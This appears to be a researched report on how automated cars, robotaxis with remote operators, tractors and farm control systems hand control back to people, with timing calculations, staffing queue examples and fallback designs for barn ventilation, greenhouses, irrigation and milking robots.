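
Under the two most important proposals, the system would have to abandon a handover and stop the car itself if the person is still not suitably engaged when the available time runs out, and stop the car without starting a handover if there is too little time for one. Neither proposal is law yet. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group's mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments.

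### Letting go just before impact

The opposite of such a rule would be to keep driving until a crash is almost certain and then disengage. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a level 2 system, hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

A car at 70 mph covers 31 metres in a second. If the software hands over control one second before a crash, the average participant in the takeover experiments would not touch the brake before impact. The driver has sole control for that second but can do almost nothing about the crash. At level 2 the driver is responsible throughout, whatever the software is doing. Such a late handover would be worse at level 3, because the driver has been allowed to look away.

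A driver's last-moment reaction could switch Autopilot off just before a crash, so the timing doesn't show that Tesla designed it to switch off to escape blame. A crash one second after Autopilot switches off would still count in NHTSA's statistics, which use a 30-second window, and in Tesla's own, which use a five-second window according to Senator Markey's office. The five-second window would exclude a crash that happened seven seconds after the driver took over from a car that had done something dangerous.

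Most drivers in the 16 crashes had time to see the danger for themselves, though an earlier alarm might have helped. Where video was available, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, every driver had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention warning until the final minute. The drivers had largely passed the cars' checks, so having hands on the wheel is weak evidence that a driver is paying attention.

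NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) found the same pattern in a larger review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. In 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Tesla had recalled the software in December 2023 to strengthen its controls on driver attention.

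NHTSA also found handovers that the driver may not have noticed. In 55 crashes, the driver had apparently turned the wheel just enough to cancel the automatic steering, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of these crashes, 43 happened within five seconds. The agency tested rival systems, which suspended their steering help when the driver steered and then restored it automatically. That seems a safer design.

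Late takeover requests appear in vehicle tests as well as in one manufacturer's crash records. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations beyond their limits. On average, one issued its request 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds.

Sometimes the request to take over comes late because the software doesn't detect a problem. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that an updated detection system might have affected three of the nine.

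Deliberate takeovers can also end in a crash. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, counted US crashes of level 4 and 5 vehicles. In sideswipes and backing crashes, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 13 of 410 cases with nobody at the wheel, and in 10 of 32 cases where a safety driver had intentionally switched the system off beforehand. This suggests that switching the system off doesn't necessarily end the danger. It doesn't show that the takeovers caused the crashes, because safety drivers tend to intervene when a collision is already likely.

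### When to request and when to stop

The system should compare the time left before the hazard with the time a slow driver needs:

request a takeover only if time to hazard > slow driver's takeover time + time to deal with the hazard.

Otherwise, it should stop the car itself.

The older drivers who had been reading, for example, took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail typical of such data, one driver in 20 needs more than about 7.8 seconds. For the second term, Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover time from the total time recommended in each of ten experiments. The difference averaged 6 seconds.

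Now suppose that the roadworks are 400 metres ahead and the car is doing 120 km/h, so it has 12 seconds:

- average driver: 4.3 + 6 = 10.3 seconds, so the system would request a takeover
- slow driver: 7.8 + 6 = 13.8 seconds, so it would stop the car itself

If the system used the average, one driver in 20 would first touch the controls 4.2 seconds or less before reaching the roadworks, when they are at most about 140 metres away. Stopping with hard braking, at 6 m/s², takes 93 metres, which leaves the driver at most 1.4 seconds to work out what is wrong.

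The answer is sensitive to the second term, the 6 seconds. That figure already includes some allowance for slow drivers, so adding it to a slow driver's time is cautious. One experiment that Liang and colleagues cite found that 4 seconds was enough to keep collisions to its target rate. Using 4 seconds reduces the total to 11.8 seconds, in which case the system could request a takeover, but only barely. The takeover time is also uncertain. It comes from a simulator experiment without much urgency, so some drivers may have taken their time, but they may also have been expecting the alarm.

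Stopping on a motorway has its own dangers, so a manufacturer shouldn't simply choose the largest numbers. Drivers may also mistake very early requests for false alarms. A better solution is to detect the hazard sooner, through longer-range sensors or warnings from other vehicles, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. The car can also start slowing down as it issues the request, which gives the driver more time. At 80 km/h, it takes 18 seconds to cover 400 metres, compared with 12 seconds at 120 km/h.

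If the hazard is only 3 seconds away, a handover is useless, and the system should brake or steer for as long as it can. This rule can't help when the software fails to detect the hazard, as in the FSD crashes.

### A farmer in the cab

Some farmers will ride in an automated tractor while doing other work. The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues were of road vehicles, so their figures are only a rough guide to how a farmer would respond. Someone who has turned round to watch the implement may need longer to take control than a driver reading a book. A farmer wearing ear defenders may not hear an alarm, so a vibrating seat would probably work better.

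Rough figures are enough to decide when to hand over control in most field work. Deere's newer cameras detect an obstacle at 24 metres, which a tractor at 12 km/h covers in about 7 seconds. The slow driver needs longer than that just to touch the controls. But the tractor can stop in about 4.4 metres on level ground, and there is usually nothing behind it. It should therefore stop first and hand over at a standstill, when the farmer has time to look around and see who is near the machine.

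The choice is harder on a public road with a loaded trailer and a line of cars behind. At 40 km/h, the tractor would travel 153 metres in the slow driver's 13.8 seconds, so it would have to detect trouble much farther ahead than it does in the field. UN Regulation 157 covers passenger and goods vehicles, and Regulation 185 adds some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), but neither covers tractors. Until someone has tested farmers in these road conditions, the safest course is for the farmer to take the wheel before the tractor leaves the field.

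## Handing control to a remote operator or someone on site

A driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane has no driver to take over, and some field robots have no seat for one. Someone has to take control over a data link or travel to the machine. Connecting remotely is much faster, but a remote operator knows little beyond what the machine sends.

### From the call for help to the tow truck

A remote handover usually begins when the car requests help. At Waymo, software assigns each request to a free staff member with the right training, and remote staff do not watch particular cars for trouble. Tesla's operators cannot connect to a car at will, according to the company's letter to Senator Markey. Relying on requests from the car lets a small staff cover a large fleet, but a car that has not detected its own mistake will not send a request.

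Once a remote operator is free, the software connects them to the car. Before a Tesla accepts direct remote control, its system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition. The operator then has to work out what is happening. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows its staff what the car's sensors detect, including sound, and the car's planned actions. Motional, another robotaxi developer, gives its staff video from the outside cameras but no video or audio from the cabin, so they would not be able to see if a passenger collapsed.

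That design would not satisfy *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas and on predefined routes. If a manufacturer's safety plan relies on a remote operator, the vehicle must have cameras facing inwards and outwards. Passengers must be able to call the operator, who must be able to open any powered doors.

The operator may only need to approve the car's own plan. In an example from Motional, a car finds a pickup area blocked, and the operator suggests changing lanes twice instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. The software checks the suggestion before acting on it. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

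If none of this works, someone has to go to the vehicle. Motional leaves the car where it is and may send nearby field staff. A senior Waymo team in the United States deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

### Advice, remote driving and recovery on site

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving | Recovery on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Seconds, once someone answers | Seconds, but the driver must then stay with the car | Minutes to hours |
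| Data link | Messages and some video; short gaps do little harm | Continuous video with very little delay | None after the person arrives |
| If the link fails | The software is still driving, if it can cope with the place | The car has lost its driver | Nothing changes |
| Main weakness | The software may accept bad advice | Delay and lost connections | Travel time, and danger to the person on the road |

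Delay matters most in remote driving. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research on the delay at which remote assistance becomes unsafe. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Motional's link takes 300 milliseconds to send information from the car and 80 to send information back.

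Motional does not allow remote driving, but its figures show how far a car would travel during the delay. In 380 milliseconds, a car travels 1.7 metres at 10 mph and 5.1 metres at 30 mph, and it travels further while the driver reacts. The shorter distance at low speed is a good reason for Tesla's 10 mph limit.

In remote assistance, the link's delay matters much less than the time a person takes to think. Markey's office criticises Waymo because its link to staff in the Philippines takes 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 within the United States. But a pedestrian can walk 14 metres while an operator studies the scene for ten seconds, so the car must check for people again just before it moves, wherever the operator is.

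The car is good at checking whether a path is clear but much worse at checking an operator's advice about what a scene means, because it requests that advice when it cannot interpret the scene itself. It can therefore wait for a cyclist but still follow bad advice to pass a stopped school bus.

The operator's view can also fail for the same reason as the car's. If the car stopped because of mud on a camera, the operator's image from that camera is obscured too. A protocol should therefore name other sources of information, such as a call to the passengers, a road authority's camera or a police officer at the scene.

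### Driving remotely only where the car could stop by itself

Brettin and colleagues propose keeping remotely controlled cars to places where a dedicated system could stop them safely. They reason that a car whose driving software was designed for construction sites, for instance, should not need to call an operator there. If the software was not designed for such sites, nobody can count on it to stop the car safely there when the link to the operator drops.

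The dedicated system resolves this because its only task is to reach a good stopping place. ISO's standard for automated stops instead treats the stop as a function of the driving system. British guidance, BSI Flex 1886, is closer to the proposal. It calls for enough self-driving ability on board to make a safe stop when the link fails. Germany now permits remotely driven vehicles if they have an automatic stopping function, but its ordinance does not detail how that function should work.

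Other researchers propose that the remote driver always keep enough clear road ahead for the car to brake. This is simpler, but it doesn't address the risk from the vehicle behind.

Brettin and colleagues accept that their rule limits how far remote operators can extend a car's operating domain. The more difficult the places where a company wants its cars to drive, the more the stopping system has to detect and interpret, until it is nearly a second driving system. They leave open whether a remote driver might go beyond the limits to get people out of immediate danger, for example in a natural disaster.

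### How many cars one person can cover

The Chinese company WeRide had 40 robotaxis for each remote operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish trade report. Its rival Pony.ai had 20 per operator. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide had one operator for every three cars, so a company's average can hide large differences between places.

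Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars per person on duty includes parked cars. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that the company's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 in an average hour. If cars average 15 miles an hour on the road (an assumption), about 1,600 were moving at once, or 23 for each person on duty.

Fewer staff per car are available for a serious incident, because only the American team handles collisions. About half of the 70 people on duty work in the United States, which leaves at most 35 people for 3,000 cars, or one for every 86.

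None of these ratios shows how long a car will wait for an answer, which also depends on how often cars call and how long each case takes. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so the following example uses WeRide's ratio and invented figures for the rest.

An operator has 400 cars and 10 people on duty. Each car calls once every two hours, and a case takes two minutes on average. The 200 calls an hour create 400 minutes of work, enough to keep 6.7 people busy. If calls arrive independently and the length of cases varies randomly, the Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, gives a 17% chance that all ten people are busy when a car calls. The average wait is that chance, multiplied by the minutes per case and divided by the number of spare people:

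0.17 × 2 ÷ (10 − 6.7) ≈ 0.1 minutes, or about 6 seconds.

The wait then grows much faster than the number of calls:

| Calls per hour | Share of time staff are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 6 seconds |
| 240 | 80% | 25 seconds |
| 270 | 90% | 80 seconds |
| 285 | 95% | 3.3 minutes |
| 300 or more | 100% | Keeps growing until calls fall |

A 35% rise in calls, from 200 to 270, makes the average wait about 13 times as long. A company that cuts staff until they are busy nearly all the time will save money on ordinary days but have no spare capacity when calls surge.

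Suppose the traffic lights fail and 100 of the 400 cars call at once. Ten people can clear five cases a minute, so the last of those cars waits nearly 20 minutes. Ordinary calls keep arriving at 3.3 a minute, so the queue shrinks by only 1.7 cases a minute and takes about an hour to clear. If the cases are harder than usual and take four minutes each, the staff clear only 2.5 a minute and the queue never shrinks. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that a spike in requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025.

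Hiring for such a day is expensive, because the company would need about 50 people on duty instead of 10 to answer all 100 cars within two minutes. Sorting the queue by danger costs far less. If five of the 100 cars are stopped in fast traffic and move to the front, all five will reach someone within about a minute, because one of the ten people becomes free every 12 seconds on average. The company can also reduce the number of calls by running fewer cars. When its staff are stretched, Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more people or moves cases to another centre.

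Staff also get tired. Aurora puts its remote specialists on 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No federal standard governs their shifts or breaks. Waymo judges its staff partly on how quickly they handle a case, which keeps the queue short but could encourage someone to approve a path before looking at it properly.

### Stay, limp or rejoin the traffic

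Once the operator sees the stopped car, the hardest decision may be whether to move it. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, argue that research and regulation mostly don't address what happens after the car stops. They try to work out what should happen next for privately owned cars.

They first list almost 30 reasons why a car might make a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some are failures or changed conditions within the operating domain, such as a software error, a dead spot in the radio network or sudden ice. Others arise when the car reaches the edge of its domain, for example because its sensors no longer provide reliable information. The rest are events that the designers did not expect or chose to leave out, such as passengers behaving wrongly.

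The cause of the stop determines whether waiting will help. A car that has stopped for heavy rain may be able to continue when the rain eases, but waiting will not fix a broken sensor.

For five of the reasons, Kröger and Brettin drew "scenario trees" in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. Each tree starts from one cause and branches through yes-or-no questions, each leading to another question or to an outcome. For a power failure, the questions might be whether the backup supply has taken over, then whether the car can still steer, and then whether the operator can still see anything.

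In most cases the car could safely begin its manoeuvre and stop, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. The authors ask whether such cars need continuous monitoring from outside, which would remove the savings from having operators wait for the car to call. Many branches of the trees ended with the car returning to traffic for a while, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, because staying put was riskier. The trees don't include probabilities, so they show what an operator might face but not how often.

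The operator can leave the car where it is, let it limp to a better place or return it to normal driving. There is a strong case for moving a car stopped in a motorway lane, but the link may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to move. Speeds are lower on a city street, so a risky move gains less, although the operator should still try to clear the lane.

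The hard shoulder is usually the best place for a car to stop on a motorway, and sometimes the car should stay there even after the problem has gone. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² takes about 14 seconds and 193 metres to reach 100 km/h. A vehicle already doing 100 km/h covers 386 metres in that time, so it will have to brake if it is less than 193 metres behind when the car pulls out. Unless the shoulder is long and clear enough for the car to build up speed first, the operator may do better to wait for a recovery crew.

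Partial failures are particularly hard to handle. A car that has lost its backup power supply may still drive well, but one more fault could leave it without steering. It runs that risk for a minute or two if it drives to the next exit, and for much longer if it finishes a half-hour trip. Kröger and Brettin found that the rules give no guidance on such cases.

Sometimes both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car in this position should not have been driving there, and that manufacturers should restrict the operating domain to places where a stop would be acceptable. This would greatly limit use on motorways without shoulders, but it requires manufacturers to address the problem before an operator has to.

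Kröger and Brettin also find it paradoxical to hand the most difficult situations to a person when the purpose of automation was to remove human error. An operator who has had little to do must suddenly understand a complicated scene, perhaps with poor data and on a night shift, and mistakes are likely. A better driving system could check itself for faults and plan its way back into traffic. They think this is feasible but expect outside help to remain essential in the early years.

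### What must happen before the car moves again

Under the EU's 2022 regulation, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own software "or/and" an operator has confirmed that the cause of the manoeuvre is no longer present. A software check alone can therefore be enough. The rule for collisions has the same weakness, because the car may resume normal operation once either its software or an operator has confirmed that it is safe to do so. In a case like Cruise's, the software that misread the collision could repeat the mistake when it runs the check.

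ISO 23793-1, the standard for automated stops, is stricter. Kröger and Brettin report that it always requires a person to interact with the system before operation resumes. That rule is better, at least after a collision or a fault, but the interaction can be as little as a click, so a protocol should also specify what the person must look at first.

The EU regulation does not let the remote operator drive. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, however, the operator may ask the stationary vehicle to move itself to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever capability it has left. At that speed, it could reach a shoulder 30 metres away in 18 seconds, but an exit a kilometre away would take ten minutes.

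This option seems to conflict with the rule that the cause must have gone, since a car that needs to use its "remaining performance" is presumably still faulty. The most likely reading is that the car is moving from one minimal risk condition to a safer one, but the regulation does not say this explicitly.

Someone at the scene may drive the vehicle manually, at no more than 6 km/h unless it has a proper driver's seat and manual mode. They can walk beside it with a remote control if they stay within 10 metres and keep it in direct sight. Unless it has failed, the driving system must keep detecting obstacles and help the person stop the vehicle.

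National rules differ on who may solve the problem. In Germany, the remote operator checks the manoeuvres the car proposes and suggests another if the car requests one. In Switzerland, if the driving system cannot move the car, only a driver on site may move it. None of the rules that Kröger and Brettin examined explains how to remove a car whose fault persists. The EU leaves the takeover procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual, so a city's police may have to learn a different procedure for each make of robotaxi.

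### When the operator is a farmer with a phone

Unlike an operator in a remote centre, a farmer who supervises a tractor by phone has no colleague to take the next call while they are busy. The tractor and the phone may also lose coverage at different times. If each has a signal 90% of the time, independently of the other, an alert will get through immediately only 81% of the time.

Silence from the tractor can mean that all is well or that an alert has not got through. The tractor should send a short message every minute or so, and the farmer's phone should sound an alarm if several fail to arrive. The alarm works even when the phone has no signal, because missing messages trigger it. Without it, a farmer could assume that a tractor was working when it had been standing still since midnight.

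Driving to stopped tractors often takes more of the farmer's time than checking them by phone. As an invented example, suppose that four tractors each stop once every two hours, each stop takes three minutes to check on video, and one stop in ten needs a visit with a 40-minute round trip. The video checks take six minutes of every hour and the visits take eight. During each visit, the other three tractors will stop about once between them, and the farmer will probably be driving when that alert arrives. If the farmer doesn't answer an alert within a few minutes, it should go to a second person.

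A handset with its own radio link lets someone on site control the machine without the mobile network, and it is the only practical way to move a machine that has no cab. The EU's limits for controlling a car remotely while walking beside it, 6 km/h and direct sight, would also suit a tractor. The EU's maximum distance of 10 metres may be too short, because an operator that close to a wide implement could be inside the area it sweeps when the tractor turns. The operator should walk round the machine before moving it, since the implement can hide someone from both the operator and the cameras.

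ISO's farm standard mainly addresses manufacturers, so farms need other guidance on supervision. Britain has a code of practice for autonomous farm machinery, BS 8646, and Australian grain growers and machinery makers published one in 2021. Whichever code it adopts, a farm should write down how far away the supervisor may be and how long a stopped tractor may wait for a response before someone goes to check on it.

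## Returning barns, greenhouses and irrigation to manual operation

Pigs in a closed barn may die within an hour if ventilation stops, while a stopped tractor can usually wait that long for the farmer. VAL-CO, which sells barn equipment, estimates in *Avoid heat stressed pigs by avoiding these ventilation problems* that a pig could suffocate within 30 to 40 minutes without proper ventilation, although it could live two to three days without water.

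In an emergency, farms sometimes kill a herd by shutting off the barn's ventilation. *A Systematic Literature Review on Depopulation Methods for Swine* explains that staff close the openings and switch off the fans, and the pigs' own heat then kills them. Ideally, farms use this method only in barns that get hot and humid enough to kill at least 95% of the pigs in under an hour. A shutdown protocol that cut power to a faulty ventilation system would accidentally do much the same thing.

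The protocol therefore has to end the AI's control while keeping the fans, heaters and pumps running. It needs a simple fallback setting that works without the AI and keeps conditions tolerable until a person takes over.

| System | What to watch | Fallback | Manual control | Time before damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barn ventilation | Temperature at animal height, fan rotation, carbon dioxide | A separate thermostat that starts a large fan; curtains that drop open | Fan switches, curtain winch | Under an hour in hot weather |
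| Greenhouse climate | Air temperature and humidity | The grower's own fixed temperature limits | Climate computer, then hand switches for vents and screens | Perhaps an hour in strong sun or hard frost |
| Irrigation and fertiliser dosing | Water flow, soil moisture, salt content of the water | Watering by timer, with dosing off | Hand valves, premixed feed | Hours in small pots, days in deep soil |
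| Milking robot | Hours since each cow's last milking | A second robot, if there is one | Milking parlour or portable machine | Roughly half a day |

Only the barn figure has published support here. The other times are rough estimates and vary a lot with the weather, the crop and the individual cow.

### Barn ventilation

The cheapest fallback for a barn is a second thermostat that bypasses the controller. Pork Business' *Fine tune your backup systems* recommends wiring it to the first large summer fan and setting it six to eight degrees above the controller's target. If the controller fails and the barn warms by that much, the fan starts. The thermostat needs its own circuit breaker. Farms commonly put it on the controller's breaker, where a single fault disables both.

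Someone also has to turn the thermostat down as the pigs grow and need less warmth. If the controller's target falls from 70°F to 62°F and the thermostat stays at 77°F, the gap grows from 7 degrees to 15. Keeping the gap small by hand is harder when an AI changes the target every few hours. The farmer should limit how far the AI can move the target and set the thermostat just above the top of that range.

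A thermostat can't run a fan during a power cut. The University of Kentucky's *Emergency Ventilation* describes an electromagnetic device that automatically drops the sidewall curtains of naturally ventilated barns. Like a tractor's spring-applied brakes, it can be designed so that losing power triggers the safe response. A barn with solid walls needs a generator that starts automatically.

Running every fan at full speed is not safe for all animals. According to *Algorithm for Autonomous Management of a Poultry Farm by a Cyber-Physical System*, a temperature that is too low or too high can raise chick deaths in the first week from 0.7% to 14%. Full speed could save grown chickens in July but kill chicks in January, so the fallback setting has to change with the season and the age of the animals.

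Carbon dioxide is a less useful trigger than temperature. *Air Quality Assessment in Pig Farming* gives 3,000 parts per million (ppm) as the acceptable limit in animal houses, but the level can reach 6,000 in winter, when the fans run slowly to save heat. An alarm set at 3,000 would therefore go off on many ordinary winter nights. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* cites an experiment in which young turkeys gained less weight at 4,000 to 6,000 ppm than at 2,000. The University of Kentucky puts the danger of asphyxiation above 30,000.

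Judging by a rough calculation, heat usually becomes dangerous in a sealed barn before carbon dioxide does. If each grown pig breathes out 40 litres of carbon dioxide an hour and has 2 cubic metres of air, the level rises by 20,000 ppm an hour. It would take about 80 minutes to rise from 3,000 to 30,000 ppm, by which time most of the pigs could have died of heat.

If the sensors have failed too, a person can check sows directly by counting their breaths for 30 seconds. According to PIC's *Maximize Sow & Piglet Comfort for Improved Productivity*, guidance from a pig-breeding company, a sow normally takes 15 to 25 breaths a minute, and more than 50 could threaten her and her litter.

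### How long the farmer has

If the fans stop on a hot afternoon, the pigs may have only 30 minutes, the lower of VAL-CO's figures. Whether the farmer arrives in time depends partly on what triggers the alarm. Ordinary alarms warn only when the temperature around the animals is already critical, according to The Poultry Site's *Alarm Ahead of the Damage* (2016), a notice about a product from the manufacturer Big Dutchman. The product checks that each fan turns after the controller starts it, and raises an alarm within seconds if it doesn't.

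The times for answering, travel and repair below are assumptions, as is the ten-minute delay for the temperature alarm.

| Minutes | Farmer nearby, fan alarm | Farmer nearby, temperature alarm | Farmer an hour away, fan alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault to alarm | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Noticing and answering | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Travel | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Finding the fault and starting the fans by hand | 8 | 8 | 8 |
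| Total | 17 | 26 | 72 |
| Compared with 30 minutes | 13 to spare | 4 to spare | 42 too late |

The four spare minutes in the middle column would disappear if the farmer were in the shower. They are also measured up to the animals' death, and the pigs will be suffering well before then.

The University of Kentucky's limit for chickens is 20 to 30 minutes above 97°F (36°C) in still air. That period starts when the barn reaches 97°F, so there is extra time beforehand on a mild day but almost none when it is 95°F outside. If the alarm is set at 97°F, the nearby farmer needs 16 of the 20 minutes. Setting it at 90°F adds the time the barn takes to warm from 90°F to 97°F.

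A farmer who is an hour away can't save the animals by hand, even with a good alarm. The barn has to restore its air supply automatically, and the farmer has to check that it has. Controlling the fans by phone helps if the AI has chosen a bad setting, but not in a power cut. A barn with a fan alarm should have someone within 18 minutes who can restart the fans, so the farm needs a trained neighbour or a worker on call.

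Without that person, the barn depends entirely on the backup generator. If the generator fails to start in one of every 50 power cuts (an invented figure), five cuts in a hot summer give the farm about a 10% chance of losing the animals in the barn.

Many farms have lacked alarms for overheating or ventilation failure. In a Swedish survey by Nimmermark, about 30% of pig producers had an alarm for excess heat and about 20% had one for power failure and stopped fans. Poultry houses were much better equipped. Some of the pig barns may have needed alarms less because they had natural ventilation. Cost is another reason. A pig farmer told Better Farming in 2016 that there were so many fans that putting sensors on them would be "a big cost".

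There seem to be few detailed public accounts of animals dying because a ventilation controller failed, so it's hard to tell how often the cause is the software, the wiring or the power supply. Farmers may have little reason to publicise such losses.

### Greenhouse climate

A commercial greenhouse usually has a climate computer that follows simple limits. It turns on the heating below one temperature and opens the vents above another. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (2025) describes a 2024 trial at Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands in which six teams' algorithms sent their chosen limits to a computer of this kind, which then operated the equipment. This arrangement is good for a handover because the grower can remove the algorithm and leave the computer running.

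The computer then needs safe limits to follow, which the grower should choose and the AI should be unable to overwrite. Some of the teams' algorithms wrote settings for the next few days in advance, so a short loss of connection did no harm, but stored settings go out of date. Ling (2026) notes in *From thermostats to data-driven greenhouses* that several cloudy days reduce the water a crop uses, so a watering plan written for sunshine would leave the roots too wet. Keeping the AI's settings would also prolong the problem if they caused it.

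Dangerous temperatures vary by crop, but a grower can decide how far the AI may depart from the plan. *IOGRUCloud* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026), a company's account of its control system at more than 30 indoor-growing sites, lists limits for one level of autonomy. At that level, the AI may change the temperature by up to 2 °C from the crop's planned setting and the humidity by up to 5%. It may not change the hours of light or move the crop to its next growth stage, because the effects on the plants can't be reversed.

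The 2 °C limit restricts the AI's choices, and plants can survive larger swings. It is still a reasonable trigger for switching to the grower's limits if the greenhouse stays outside the band longer than a cloud or an open door would explain.

Vakhnovskyi's controllers run on site and keep working through internet outages. To guard against a faulty sensor, they take the median of several readings. This works with three or more sensors, but some zones have only two for temperature, and the median of two numbers is their average. If one sensor reads 6 °C too low, the controller's temperature estimate will be 3 °C too low, and it will heat a greenhouse that doesn't need it.

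### Irrigation and fertiliser dosing

According to a post on longform.social, an irrigation valve should close if it fails, because a valve stuck open can cause damage within hours. It should stay closed for the first few hours, but then a timer that doesn't depend on the AI should take over, because a tomato in a small pot will wilt if the valve stays closed through a hot day.

In the Dutch trial, each one-minute opening gave a pot 20 millilitres. If we assume a plant needs 400 millilitres a day, the timer has to open the valve 20 times, or every 45 minutes for 15 hours. The grower should check the pots daily and adjust the interval for the weather.

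The trial's most serious failure was of this kind. A team called Trigger based its watering on the weight of some pots on a scale. The number of pots on the scale was supposed to change as staff spaced the plants further apart, and this disrupted the algorithm so badly that it stopped watering altogether. The team intervened before the crop was lost. The organisers penalised interventions at €0.10 per pot, which made sense in a competition but would be a bad idea on a farm, because it could make staff hesitate to water dying plants.

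Limits on an AI's watering often guard against too much water rather than too little. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, let a language model propose each day's irrigation but never operate the valve. A soil-water model predicts the result, and a separate program chooses from a short list of amounts. The most it can apply is

field capacity − water already in the soil − expected rain,

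where field capacity is the water the soil can hold without draining. If the soil can hold 250 mm, contains 225 mm and should receive 10 mm of rain, the limit is 15 mm.

Giving no water is always allowed, but the program should reject that option in a drought because it compares the predicted consequences of each amount. If the figure for water already in the soil is wrong, however, the proposal, the prediction and the limit will all be wrong. Students at Carnegie Mellon University had this problem in 2020, when they built software to grow plants unattended for two weeks at a time. Faulty moisture sensors affected every team and left plants without water.

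A flow meter offers an independent check. If no water has passed through the pipe during 24 hours of dry weather, the grower should get an alarm, whatever the moisture sensors read. The alarm would also catch a dead pump, a blocked filter or a broken main, which Cannabis Business Times lists among watering failures. A few clogged drippers would barely change the total flow, so someone still has to look at the plants.

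Percentage limits need a fixed starting point. Vakhnovskyi allows the AI to change irrigation by up to 20%. If that means 20% from the crop's plan, irrigation stays within 20% of the plan. If a farm measured it from the previous day's amount, five daily increases of 20% would multiply the water by about 2.5 without breaking the rule.

Electrical conductivity is the measurement to watch for fertiliser, as it rises with the amount of dissolved salt. Vakhnovskyi's limit is 0.3 millisiemens per centimetre above or below the planned value. The Dutch trial used a fixed feed at 2.8 millisiemens per centimetre, so the same limit would have allowed a deviation of about 11% in either direction. If conductivity goes beyond the limit, the safest response is usually to switch off the dosing pump and keep watering, since most crops tolerate a day without feed better than a heavy overdose. A person can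 then mix a tank by hand and check it with a portable meter. Conductivity doesn't show which salts are in the water, so a nutrient can be missing even when the reading is correct.

### Milking robots

A milking robot can stop without immediate harm, but the cows keep producing milk. Long gaps between milkings cause discomfort and can lead to udder infections. Many farms without robots milk twice a day, so a gap of 12 hours is a reasonable point to start worrying.

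How long cows wait for milking depends on the time needed to clear the backlog as well as the length of the stop. Suppose a robot serves 60 cows, takes seven minutes for each and normally milks every cow once in nine hours. After it restarts, it needs seven hours to milk them all once. If it has been off for four hours and the cows come in no particular order, a cow that was due when the robot stopped could be milked last and go 9 + 4 + 7 = 20 hours between milkings. If the farmer fetches the cows that have waited longest first, none waits more than about 13 hours.

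When a milking robot is shut down, the farmer's manual work is mostly herding cows. The farmer first has to release any cow trapped in the robot, then get a list of cows overdue for milking, which should be available even when the robot's screen is not working. A farm that has sold its old milking parlour needs a portable milking machine or an agreement with a neighbour.

### Trials with AI in charge

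All six algorithms in the Dutch trial ran for more than two months without crashing, and all made a profit at the trial's prices. They controlled heating, vents, lamps, screens, carbon dioxide and watering, and decided when to space and harvest the plants. People could overrule them only if the whole crop was at risk or something outside the team's control had gone wrong.

Apart from the watering failure, two teams stepped in near the end to bring the harvest forward. One team's camera software had misjudged how red the tomatoes were. The other team feared whitefly damage, although the organisers' pest experts did not consider the numbers risky. The algorithms had no data from pest inspections, and staff still inspected the greenhouse and did the repairs. The trial is therefore good evidence for automatic climate control but weaker evidence for running a greenhouse without staff.

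Language models have run much smaller systems. Martin DeVido, a developer in Idaho, gave Anthropic's model Claude control of a tomato plant's lamp, heat mat, fan and water pump. dri.es' *Claude is growing a tomato plant* reports that Claude checked the plant about every 30 minutes, with no human backup. Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* reports that DeVido planted the seedlings and Claude decided how much to water.

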